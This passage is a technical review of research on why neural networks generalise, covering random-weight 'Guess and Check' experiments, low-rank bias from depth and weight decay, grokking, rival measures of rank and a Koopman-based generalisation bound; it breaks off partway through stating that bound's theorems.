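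*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, tested a procedure with no search, called Guess and Check. They repeatedly drew all the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fitted the training set. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Larger sets are impractical, since coin tosses would label 32 images correctly only once in about four billion tries. Guessed networks and those trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had similar test accuracy when their training losses, corrected for the size of the weights, were similar. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

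Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. They generated 2,000 LeNets with each method, all fitting the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every training image is classified correctly. Training then nearly stops, while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images. With a standard, smaller starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did no better at the smaller scale, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its predictions.

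Guessing still does far better than the 50% expected by chance, so the architecture accounts for much of the generalisation here. But well-trained networks are not typical of the networks that fit the training data. When Peleg and Hein used guessed networks as starting points for SGD, test accuracy improved in almost all cases, even though the guessed networks already fitted every training image. This is evidence against the stronger version of the hypothesis described in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random (2025)*, that relative volume is the main factor besides the loss that determines which networks gradient descent produces.

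The two groups also disagreed about width. Chiang and colleagues found that wider guessed networks did better at a given loss, after dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms to make losses comparable. Peleg and Hein point out that the Frobenius norm overstates how much a layer can stretch its input, and that the overstatement grows with rank, so the correction treats wide and narrow networks differently. When they instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Average accuracy, which needs no such correction, stayed nearly constant for guessed networks as width increased but rose for networks trained with SGD. In these experiments, then, the benefit of extra width came from SGD, though the architecture alone was enough to keep it from doing harm.

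### Whether more data closes the gap

Physicists have estimated volumes without guessing, using methods developed for simulating molecules. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that typical networks that fit the training data had much higher test accuracy than trained ones, and that their accuracy increased with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across four tasks, the network states that filled the most volume at low training loss generally did better than those reached by SGD. The version published in 2026 adds that this advantage was larger in narrower networks.

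Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the unfavourable results came from tiny training sets and the favourable ones from large sets. They studied sizes in between, using convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their method takes a random walk through the weight settings and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each pair of training and test accuracies. It tends to reject moves to pairs with high estimates, and once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates give the relative volumes. The table shows the most common test accuracy among settings of their smallest network that fit the training data, next to the accuracy after gradient descent.

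| Data | Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | Difference in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

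Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. This holds for the difference in accuracy, but on MNIST the ratio of the error rates grows. With 600 training digits, a typical random fit makes more than twice as many mistakes as a trained network. The experiment therefore only partly reconciles the earlier results. It also uses networks with binary weights, which may not behave like ordinary ones.

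Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume is not a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the true labels of new examples, while a bias towards simple functions is a property of the network. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias (2024)* gives a theoretical version of this argument, in which typical networks that fit the training data generalise if a much narrower network could have produced the labels.

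### Deep networks and products of random matrices

Simplicity can also mean low rank. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2023, first posted in 2021), Huh, Mobahi and colleagues conjectured that low-rank solutions take up a larger share of weight space in deeper networks. They measured rank in the network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. For a set of inputs, they computed the similarity between every pair of feature vectors and took the effective rank of the resulting matrix. In 4,096 random networks with layers of width 32, this effective rank fell as the number of layers rose from 1 to 16, with or without ReLUs.

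The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear network, which multiplies its weight matrices together. Take 2 by 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. In geometric average, such a matrix multiplies the length of a fixed vector by 1.06, and its determinant has size 0.56. A long product stretches almost every vector along its strongest direction, so its largest singular value grows by a factor of about 1.06 per matrix. The size of its determinant is the product of its two singular values and is multiplied by about 0.56 per matrix, so the smallest singular value is multiplied by about 0.56/1.06, or 0.53. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, therefore roughly doubles with each matrix and is of the order of 1,000 after ten, although every matrix in the product has full rank.

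The largest singular values of a product of random matrices separate more slowly when the matrices are larger. By a standard result in random-matrix theory, the ratio of the second singular value to the largest falls by about 13% per factor in a product of 5 by 5 Gaussian matrices. It is about a quarter after ten factors and a thousandth after 50. At width 512, the ratio falls by only 0.1% per factor and reaches a half after about 700. The ratio of the middle singular value to the largest falls by about 29% per factor at any large width. A few layers can therefore lower the effective rank considerably, but the product becomes nearly rank-one only when the depth is large compared with the width.

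The singular values of the product spread out because those of each random matrix are uneven. If all the singular values of every factor equal 1, so do those of the product, at any depth. Well-conditioned layers would therefore prevent the spreading.

Huh and colleagues found that the effect of depth persists after training. Networks of different depths all reached zero training error on the same task, but the deeper ones had features of lower effective rank. In a linear regression task, the pattern appeared with five optimisers, including an evolutionary method that uses no gradients. It also appeared when they kept the best of 100,000 random networks, although those networks did not fit the data. Starting weights don't fully explain the pattern, because shallow linear networks whose starting weights imitated the low-rank product of a 32-layer network still ended with a higher effective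 rank than deep ones.

Deep networks also did poorly on high-rank tasks. Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce linear maps of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted them all, but the final training loss rose with network depth and the rank of the map. This is consistent with the conjecture, but very deep plain networks are hard to train for other reasons, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a better optimiser might succeed.

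They then used extra depth to improve image classifiers, replacing each linear or convolutional layer with a product of several layers that had no ReLU between them. This change doesn't affect the set of functions the network can compute. With four factors per layer, the test accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-100 rose from 57.0% to 63.5%, and the effective rank of both the features and the multiplied-out weights fell. On ImageNet, two factors per layer raised the accuracy of AlexNet by 1.8 points and of the 18-layer ResNet by 0.4 points, but made networks of 34 or more layers worse.

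Since the possible functions are the same, the improvement must come from how the weights are parameterised. Low rank may not be the whole reason, because directly penalising effective rank raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.2 points, and penalising stable rank raised it by 1.3. Extra matrix factors also change the path of gradient descent, as they do in matrix factorisation.

### Random drawing in matrix factorisation

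Alexander and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis in a model simple enough to prove results about. The task, called low-rank matrix sensing, is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries, as in Gunasekar and colleagues' experiments. The estimate is a product of d factors with inner width k, sometimes with a non-linear function φ between them. Guess and Check repeatedly draws all the factors at random until the average squared error on the measurements is below a fixed threshold. An estimate that fits the measurements exactly also gives the correct values for combinations of them, so Alexander and colleagues measured test error only on weighted sums perpendicular to all the measurements.

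Their first theorem shows that fitting the measurements stops improving the test error as the width k grows with the depth fixed. The probability that a fitting matrix has a small test error approaches the probability for a matrix drawn without using the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem covers linear networks and activation functions that satisfy φ(−x) = −φ(x), such as tanh, but not the ReLU.

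With two factors, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms. By the central limit theorem, the entries approach independent Gaussian draws as k grows. The components of such a matrix along perpendicular directions are independent, so fitting the measurements doesn't help predict the unmeasured components. The result can be worse than predicting all zeros. For a hidden 5 by 5 matrix of Frobenius norm 1, predicting all zeros gives a test error of about 0.04, the average squared component. If the random entries have variance 0.2, the typical error is about 0.24.

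Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues about gradient descent on two linear factors. It guarantees a small test error with probability approaching one as the width grows, but only if the starting weights are extremely small, with a variance scale that shrinks at least as fast as k^(−13.5). The theorem on guessing keeps this scale fixed as the width grows.

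The second theorem is about depth, d. It applies to linear networks with Gaussian weights, rescaled so that the product of the weight matrices has norm 1, and a hidden matrix of rank one and norm 1. If a product fits the training data, the probability that its test error exceeds a constant times the training threshold is at most of order 1/d. Guess and Check therefore becomes reliable as depth grows, without gradient descent.

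The proof uses the fact that the singular values of a deep product spread apart, which makes the product very likely to be close to some rank-one matrix. The theorem assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the norm of every matrix of rank at most two. If two rank-one matrices gave the same measurements, their difference would have rank at most two and measurements of zero, so the difference must be zero. A nearly rank-one product that fits the measurements must therefore be close to the hidden matrix.

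The experiments used 5 by 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, with eight runs per setting. At depth two, the test error of guessing rose with width until it matched that of a single random draw. At width five, guessing's test error fell as the depth increased to ten, approaching gradient descent's. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth, although less well with the leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover. The ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that guessing took too long.

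### What carries over to real networks

Because the target has low rank in this setting, a typical wide solution, which is a full-rank matrix, generalises badly, while a typical deep solution, which is nearly rank one, generalises well. These are the ranks of the whole map, however, and with Gaussian weights the individual layers have full rank in both theorems. The theorems are therefore evidence against high-rank maps for low-rank targets, but not against high-rank layers.

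Width does not seem to harm image classifiers. Peleg and Hein found no loss of accuracy in wide guessed networks, and in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width of the main hidden layer usually raised the accuracy of random fits by one or two points. This is probably because a very wide random network gives similar outputs for similar images. If its outputs for two images have a correlation of 0.9, they have the same sign 86% of the time, so fitting one label helps to predict the other. In matrix sensing, the corresponding correlation between trained and tested directions falls to zero.

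The benefit of depth is also uncertain. Peleg and Hein found that on small image sets, deeper networks did worse when guessed and no better when trained. The theorem on depth assumes a rank-one target, for which a preference for low rank is exactly right. It doesn't specify its constants, and the growth rates for Gaussian products suggest that a product of wide layers would need hundreds of factors to come near the rank-one limit.

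The theorems also do not imply that high-rank maps would generalise well if the target had high rank. If the hidden 5 by 5 matrix had 25 independent Gaussian entries, 15 perpendicular measurements would contain no information about the other ten directions, so neither guessing nor gradient descent could predict them.

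## 2019 to 2026: whether low-rank weights go with better test accuracy

Theorems about random weights and products of matrices do not show whether the rank of a practical network's layers affects its accuracy. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) tested this by changing the singular values of trained image classifiers. Hashimoto and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that high-rank networks generalise well, although its results are mixed.

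### Changing the rank of trained networks

Goldblum and colleagues used two procedures. RankMin sets every singular value below a threshold to zero, which lowers the rank. RankMax reduces every singular value above a chosen constant to that constant, which leaves the exact rank unchanged but makes the singular values more even. They trained most of their convolutional networks for 200 passes through the data, then for 15 more at a low learning rate. During those 15 passes, they applied one of the procedures from time to time.

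They measured rank by dividing the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) by the Frobenius norm. They call this ratio effective rank, but it differs from Roy and Vetterli's measure of the same name. If all the singular values are equal, the ratio is the square root of the rank. The table shows both measures for a matrix with singular values 5, 1, 1 and 0.2.

| | Singular values | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Nuclear ÷ Frobenius |
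|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 1, 1, 0.2 | 5 | 5.20 | 1.38 |
| RankMin, threshold 0.5 | 5, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 5.20 | 1.35 |
| RankMax, constant 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0.2 | 2 | 2.46 | 1.71 |

RankMax more than halves both norms here, while RankMin hardly changes them. RankMax is also likely to disturb a trained network more than RankMin, because it alters the directions with the largest singular values. When Yunis removed the smaller half of the singular values from nearly every matrix in several trained networks, the networks still performed almost as well.

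Goldblum and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with and without skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and a fully connected network. They also repeated the convolutional experiments with adversarial training, which slightly alters each training image to make the network misclassify it. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Data and network | Training | Unmodified | RankMin | RankMax |
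|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 94.66% | 94.44% | 93.66% |
| CIFAR-10, no skip connections | ordinary | 92.95% | 92.42% | 91.71% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | ordinary | 58.79% | 58.06% | 58.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 73.08% | 72.57% | 72.67% |
| CIFAR-100, no skip connections | ordinary | 72.13% | 71.28% | 71.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | adversarial | 79.37% | 78.34% | 80.00% |
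| CIFAR-10, no skip connections | adversarial | 79.57% | 78.52% | 79.43% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | adversarial | 50.88% | 50.22% | 51.04% |
| CIFAR-100, no skip connections | adversarial | 50.47% | 49.37% | 50.93% |

With ordinary training, the unmodified network always did best. RankMin beat RankMax by 0.7 to 0.8 points on the two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. RankMax won the other three comparisons, but by only about 0.1 points, or ten images out of 10,000. With adversarial training, RankMax beat RankMin every time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and beat the unmodified network in three of four cases. Goldblum and colleagues give no standard errors, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

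They also tested an earlier claim by Langenberg and colleagues that low-rank weights make networks more robust to attack. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 classified 35.55% of the attacked images correctly with RankMax, 35.38% unmodified and 33.68% with RankMin. After ordinary training, under a weaker attack of 1/255, RankMax lowered accuracy to 22.01%, compared with 31.98% unmodified and 31.53% with RankMin.

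### How the experiment became evidence for high rank

Goldblum and colleagues write in their abstract that rank "does not correlate with generalization or robustness in a practical setting", but in their introduction they write that regularisation towards high rank "often outperforms" regularisation towards low rank. RankMax beat RankMin in seven of the nine comparisons, but its only clear wins came with adversarial training, so the abstract is the better summary for ordinary training. RankMax's losses on CIFAR-10 in ordinary training are still weak evidence against high rank, because the network had only a few passes at a low learning rate to recover from the changes to its strongest directions.

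In 2023, Hashimoto and colleagues cited the experiment for the claim that networks can generalise well even with high-rank weights. The results support this modest claim. Hashimoto and colleagues also cited it as evidence that rank is high near the input and low near the output, which is why they apply the Koopman-based bound to lower layers and older bounds to higher ones. Goldblum and colleagues plot the effective rank of every filter in ResNet-18, but they do not discuss such a pattern. They use the plot to confirm that their procedures work and that training lowers the effective rank from its initial value.

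By 2025, the claim had become stronger. Hashimoto and colleagues cited the same experiment as showing that networks generalise well when their weights are high-rank and have large singular values. Goldblum and colleagues did not test this combination. RankMax raises the effective rank by reducing the largest singular values.

### Larger weights can beat smaller ones

Goldblum and colleagues did find some evidence in favour of larger weights in a separate experiment. They replaced weight decay with the penalty

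| (sum of squared weights) − μ² |,

which pulls the norm of the weights towards μ instead of zero. They set μ slightly above the norm that weight decay had produced. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 94.86% over ten runs with this penalty, 94.06% with weight decay and 93.46% with neither. When they normalised the input images, the advantage over weight decay fell to 0.23 points.

This network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs to a standard mean and variance, so doubling the weights before that step doesn't change what the network computes. It does make each training step smaller relative to the weights, so the new penalty may have helped by changing the effective learning rate. Goldblum and colleagues also tested networks without batch normalisation, where the norm matters more. Networks with the larger norm still did better, by 0.13 to 0.50 points, but these differences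 are less than two standard errors.

These results weaken the case that small norms explain generalisation, but they are not evidence that high rank does, because multiplying a matrix by two doubles its norm without changing any measure of its rank.

### Why weight decay lowers rank

Galanti and colleagues explain how stochastic gradient descent with weight decay can produce nearly low-rank weights whatever the training data are. Suppose each step uses a batch of B examples, a learning rate μ, and a penalty of λ times the squared weights. One step replaces a weight matrix W with

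(1 − 2μλ) · W − μ · (average gradient over the batch).

In a fully connected layer, the gradient for a single example is a rank-one matrix. Each step therefore shrinks the old matrix slightly and adds a matrix of rank at most B. After n steps,

W now = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ · (W n steps ago) + a matrix of rank at most nB.

The first term shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the weights consist almost entirely of recent updates. If the norm of W has settled, then W divided by its norm is within a distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

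B · ln(2/ε) / (2μλ).

If we measure distance with the spectral norm, every singular value beyond this number is at most ε times the largest. For a convolutional layer, the limit is multiplied by the number of image positions where the layer applies its filters.

The limit on rank falls with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, and it doesn't depend on width. Without weight decay there is no limit, because nothing removes the initial random matrix or the old updates. Galanti and colleagues confirmed these trends in ResNet-18, fully connected networks and a small vision transformer.

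The limit is very loose. Galanti and colleagues' example is a fully connected network of width 10,000, with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For ε = 0.3, the limit is about 7,100, which is below the width. For ε = 0.1, it is about 11,200, which exceeds the width and so rules out no possible rank. Their experiments count the singular values above a thousandth of the largest, and for ε = 0.001 the limit is 28,500. The limit rises to 3.8 million, even for ε = 0.1, with a more usual batch size of 128 and λ = 0.0005. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism that lowers rank but doesn't predict the rank of an ordinary network.

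### Smaller batches, lower rank and higher accuracy

Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, keeping the initial learning rate and weight decay fixed. They chose settings at which every network fitted the training data perfectly. As the batch size fell, the average rank of the weight matrices fell and test accuracy rose. They hypothesise that if two networks both fit the training data and differ in only one training setting, the one with the lower average rank will generalise better. But they call the effect on generalisation "marginal" and say that low rank is probably not necessary for networks to generalise.

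Batch size affects much besides rank. Over the 500 passes in this experiment, a batch size of 8 gives 16 times as many updates as a batch size of 128. Each update uses a noisier gradient and also applies weight decay. In one of Galanti and colleagues' settings, the learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls tenfold three times, and the weight decay coefficient λ is 0.006. Weight decay alone would then shrink the initial weights to about 74% of their size at a batch size of 128, and to less than 1% at a batch size of 8.

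The initial weights are random and high-rank, so the measured rank partly reflects how much of them is left after training. Removing them could improve accuracy even if low rank has no effect of its own. In Advani and Saxe's linear model, leftover initial weights add directly to the test error, whatever the rank of the learned part. A network trained with small batches might do better because its weights contain less of this random noise, or because noisier gradients lead to different solutions. In both cases, low rank would be a side effect.

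### Strong weight decay in two-layer networks

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, derive a much lower limit on rank for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They assume that training has reached a point where the gradient, including the weight-decay term, is zero for every possible batch. Swapping one example in a batch for another then leaves the total at zero, so all examples must contribute equally, and each contribution must be zero. The weight-decay term, a multiple of the first-layer matrix V, must therefore cancel the gradient from each example, which has rank one. They conclude that V has rank one, or at most two if the strength of the decay differs between examples.

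The assumption requires every row of V to be parallel to every training input, because each row of an example's gradient is a multiple of that example's input. Unless all the inputs lie on one line, only V = 0 satisfies it. The exact theorem is therefore of almost no use for real data.

Chen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If no batch gradient has a norm above ε, then V is within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix, where λ is now the strength of the decay on V. In their experiment on Californian house prices, B was 16 and most batch gradients had a norm below 2. Even with ε = 2 and λ = 1, the strongest decay they used, V is only guaranteed to be within 64 of a rank-one matrix. A random matrix of the same size with entries of variance 0.01 has a norm of about 26, so this guarantee is also too weak to explain low rank in the experiment.

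Weight decay had a strong effect on rank. The house-price data have eight input features, so V can have rank at most eight. Its stable rank was close to one at decay strengths of 0.1 and 1, while V was almost full-rank at 0.01 and below. On MNIST, with 32,768 hidden units, raising the decay from 0.00001 to 1 lowered the stable rank from 600 to about 1.

The evidence that this improved generalisation is less convincing. Chen and colleagues report that the generalisation error was smallest with strong decay, but they define it as test error minus training error, and strong decay raised the training error. For example, if training error rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and test error from 0.45 to 0.52, the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02 even though predictions on new data are worse. They also plot the absolute value of the gap, which falls to zero wherever the gap changes sign.

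The improved error bound replaces the product of the layer's two dimensions with their sum, as earlier low-rank bounds would suggest. For the house-price network, this lowers the main term from about 50 to about 18, before constants. Both bounds are vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

Weight decay can also produce low rank in networks that predict badly, so low rank is not a reliable sign of a good network. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) trained small networks on 1,000 random inputs whose labels came from a rapidly oscillating function. As they increased the decay, the layers moved closer to rank one on average, even when the networks misclassified many examples. They also proved an upper bound on average stable rank that depends on the decay and the number of layers but not on how well the network fits the data.

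### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data quickly but predict new data badly for a long time, and then improve suddenly. This pattern, called grokking, is useful for studying rank because training error is already close to zero before test performance improves, so a better fit to the training data can't explain the improvement.

Yunis reproduced grokking in a one-layer Transformer that learned modular addition (addition with wrap-around, as on a clock) and in a 12-layer fully connected network that classified MNIST digits. In both, the validation loss, measured on examples outside the training set, fell at the same time as the effective rank of the weight matrices. Without enough weight decay, neither fell, except when Yunis trained on 90% of the data. In that case, the network generalised with no weight decay, and its effective rank again fell at the same time.

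Yunis suggests that the network first memorises the training data, and that weight decay then pushes it towards a low-rank solution that generalises. The timing fits this account, but weight decay also reduces the norm of the weights throughout. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), citing Liu and colleagues, describes the weight norm as governing grokking. The study controls for the norm by holding it throughout training at a fixed multiple of its value when an unconstrained network groks, so that other properties can be followed while the norm stays constant.

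*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) comes closer to testing rank itself. It penalises the entropy of each matrix's squared singular values, scaled to sum to one. This entropy is the logarithm of Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, except that their measure doesn't square the singular values. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change the entropy, so unlike weight decay, the penalty doesn't directly reward small weights. The penalty brought on grokking and gave the lowest-rank networks of any method in the study. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) also proposes a penalty that lowers rank, for networks whose outputs don't depend on the scale of their weights.

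These experiments are better evidence for a causal role than correlations across batch sizes. But they use tasks that probably have low-rank solutions. Yunis notes that the known solution for modular addition combines a few waves, so its weight matrices have low rank. A preference for low rank helps to find such a solution, as it does in matrix completion with a low-rank target. Yunis also points out that this preference could be less useful for a language model, which may have to memorise many rare words.

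The pattern is weaker in larger networks. Yunis trained an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model, and found that effective rank generally fell during training and fell further with more weight decay. Moderate decay could improve performance on new data, but very strong decay made the weights collapse. In another experiment, the middle layers had lower effective rank in networks trained on true labels than in those trained on random labels. Effective rank, unlike exact rank, can therefore distinguish learning from memorising in these cases. This doesn't show that low effective rank causes good generalisation, because random labels are harder to fit and also change the weights in other ways.

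### Six measures that disagree

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure rank in at least six ways, and the matrix with the higher rank by one measure can have the lower rank by another. The table compares two 100 by 100 matrices. One has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, and the other has 20 singular values of 1 and 80 of zero.

| Measure | Used by | One of 10, 99 of 1 | 20 of 1, 80 of 0 |
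|---|---|---|---|
| Number above a thousandth of the largest | Galanti and colleagues | 100 | 20 |
| Nuclear norm ÷ Frobenius norm | Goldblum and colleagues | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Effective rank | Yunis | 88 | 20 |
| Effective rank with squared singular values | *At-Grok Is Not Converged* | 19.7 | 20 |
| Stable rank | Chen and colleagues | 2.0 | 20 |
| Frobenius norm ÷ spectral norm | Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori | 1.4 | 4.5 |

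(Yunis reports the entropy itself, divided by the rank, but this gives the same order here if we divide by the full width of 100 in both cases.) The matrix with one dominant singular value has the higher rank by the first three measures, but is almost rank one by stable rank. Trained networks often contain matrices like this, with a few strong learned directions on top of a random bulk, so a study that uses stable rank can find low-rank weights where a study that uses another measure finds high-rank ones.

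Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori report low ratios of Frobenius norm to spectral norm for pre-trained language models with up to six billion parameters. This ratio also makes values look small because it is the square root of the usual stable rank. For a random matrix of width 4,096, the ratio is only about 32, while the stable rank is about 1,024.

The studies of convolutional networks measure different matrices. Galanti and colleagues place each filter in one row, so a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 filters gives a 64 by 576 matrix. Goldblum and colleagues use the matrix that maps the layer's whole input to its whole output. For the same layer and 32 by 32 images, this matrix has 65,536 rows and columns. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) measures the entropy of the hidden representations, not the weights, although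 other grokking research uses "spectral entropy" for both.

### What else changes when rank changes

Even with a common measure, the experiments would not isolate the effect of rank. Weight decay lowers the norm, removes the initial weights, changes the effective learning rate in networks with batch normalisation, and can raise the training error. Small batches add updates and gradient noise. Any of these changes could affect accuracy.

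Changing the spectrum directly avoids some of these problems, but it also changes the norms. RankMax, for example, reduces the spectral norm. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (Sanyal and colleagues, 2019) reports that lowering each layer's stable rank improved accuracy across several kinds of image classifier, including ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks. Smaller weights could explain this improvement, because lowering the stable rank while the spectral norm stays the same also lowers the Frobenius norm. The apparent conflict with Goldblum and colleagues' conclusion that rank hardly matters may therefore not be real. Smaller weights could also explain Huh and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, in which penalising stable rank helped much more than penalising effective rank.

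Most of the results are compatible if low rank is largely a by-product. Small batches and weight decay would then lower the rank and improve accuracy by separate mechanisms, and changing the rank at the end of training would have little effect, as Goldblum and colleagues found. The grokking experiments are harder to explain this way, but they would make sense if low rank directly improves accuracy on tasks with low-rank solutions. None of these results shows that high rank improves accuracy in ordinary training.

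### An experiment that would isolate rank

Stable rank depends only on the Frobenius and spectral norms, so no experiment can change it while holding both norms fixed. The other properties in the dispute can change while both norms stay fixed. For example, the singular values (2, 1, 1) and (2, √2, 0) give the same two norms, but the effective rank is 2.83 for the first set and 1.97 for the second, and the determinant is 2 and 0 respectively. An experiment that held both norms fixed in this way would test the property that matters for the Koopman-based bound.

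An experimenter could write each layer as W = UΣVᵀ, fix the singular values in Σ, and train only the rotations U and V. Networks with different spectra but the same two norms would start from the same rotations and use the same data, batch size and learning rate. The experimenter would leave out batch normalisation to keep the norms meaningful, and compare test accuracy at equal training loss over many random seeds. They would also record the number of steps needed to reach that loss, since some spectra may be harder to train. Repeating the comparison at several widths, and on tasks with known low-rank and high-rank solutions, would show whether the best spectrum depends on the task. An experimenter could instead change the spectrum with an optimiser that raises rank, but this would also change the path of training.

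Fixing the singular values from the start excludes any benefit from how they change during training. A second experiment could test for that benefit using Galanti and colleagues' result. Researchers could record every layer's singular values throughout a small-batch run, then force a large-batch run to follow them at corresponding stages of training. If the large-batch network became as accurate as the small-batch one, the singular values would account for the benefit of small batches. If its accuracy did not change, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as gradient noise or the directions the network learns.

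## 2023 to 2024: a bound that shrinks for well-conditioned full-rank weights

Norm-based bounds grow whenever any singular value of a weight matrix grows. Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-Based Bound for Generalization*, derived a bound that divides by the determinant of each matrix, so raising a small singular value can lower it. They published a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2024, where they present the bound as a complement to the low-rank theories and not as a refutation. For square weight matrices, and leaving out factors that don't depend on the weights, it is

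R ≤ (1/√n) · ∏ ( Sⱼˢ / √|det Wⱼ| ),

where R is the Rademacher complexity, n the number of examples, Sⱼ the spectral norm of layer j, and s a number slightly larger than half the width. The determinant comes from measuring how much each layer can enlarge a function.

### A network as a chain of linear operators

The Koopman operator of a map f turns a function h into h(f(x)). If f(x) = 2x and h(y) = e^(−y²), the result is e^(−4x²). The operator is linear even when f is not, because composing a sum of two functions with f gives the sum of the two compositions. Researchers mostly use these operators to study dynamical systems.

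Suppose a network with two weight matrices computes g(W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), where φ is the activation function and g is a fixed function that turns the last layer's output into a single number. Writing K with a subscript for the Koopman operator of each map, the network is

f = K(W₁) K(b₁) K(φ) K(W₂) K(b₂) g.

The operators act from right to left, so the construction starts at the output and works back to the input. It first turns g(y) into g(y + b₂), then into g(W₂y + b₂), and so on.

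Measuring how much an operator enlarges a function requires a norm for functions. Hashimoto and colleagues use the norm of a Sobolev space, a set of functions whose values and derivatives are both limited in total size. For a function h of one variable, counting only the first derivative, the squared norm is ∫h² + ∫(h′)². For h(x) = e^(−x²), each integral is about 1.25, so the squared norm is about 2.5.

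In d dimensions, the definition uses the Fourier transform ĥ, which splits h into waves of different frequencies ω:

‖h‖² = ∫ |ĥ(ω)|² · (1 + |ω|²)ˢ dω.

With a larger s, rapid oscillation increases the norm more. If s is greater than d/2, there is a constant B such that no value of h exceeds B‖h‖. The norm is infinite for any function that doesn't decay far from the origin, including every constant except zero, so g has to be something like e^(−|y|²).

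### Where the determinant comes from

In these spaces, h(x) is the inner product of h with an element that depends only on x and has length at most B. The calculation of how well functions match random signs is therefore the same as for linear functions, with ‖f‖ in place of the length of the weight vector. It shows that the complexity is at most B/√n times the largest possible ‖f‖. In turn, ‖f‖ is at most ‖g‖ times the product of the operator norms, where an operator's norm is the largest factor by which it can increase a function's norm. Adding a bias only shifts a function, so its operator has norm 1 however large the bias is.

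The weights do change the norm. In one dimension, replacing x with tx squeezes the graph of h horizontally by a factor of t, which divides ∫h² by t. It also makes every slope t times steeper, so ∫(h′)² grows by a factor of t²/t = t. For h(x) = e^(−x²), the squared norm becomes about 1.25 · (1/t + t).

| t | Squared norm of e^(−(tx)²) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 125 |
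| 0 | infinite |

The factor 1/t is the reciprocal of the determinant of the one-by-one matrix t. It makes the norm grow without limit as t approaches zero and the hump flattens into a horizontal line.

The general case needs two changes of variables. Substituting y = Wx in the Fourier transform of h(Wx) gives ĥ(W⁻ᵀω)/|det W|, because W changes volumes by a factor of |det W|. Squaring this puts the determinant in the denominator twice. Substituting η = W⁻ᵀω in the norm then cancels one of the two, which leaves

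‖K(W)h‖² = (1/|det W|) · ∫ |ĥ(η)|² · (1 + |Wᵀη|²)ˢ dη.

The matrix Wᵀ lengthens η by at most the spectral norm S, so the last factor grows by at most max(1, S²ˢ). Taking square roots,

norm of K(W) ≤ max(1, Sˢ) / √|det W|.

The numerator limits how much steeper W can make a function, and the denominator accounts for how much W expands volume.

### The two theorems

The first theorem covers networks in which every layer has width d and every weight matrix is invertible. If each spectral norm is at most C and each determinant is at least D in absolute value, then for L layers

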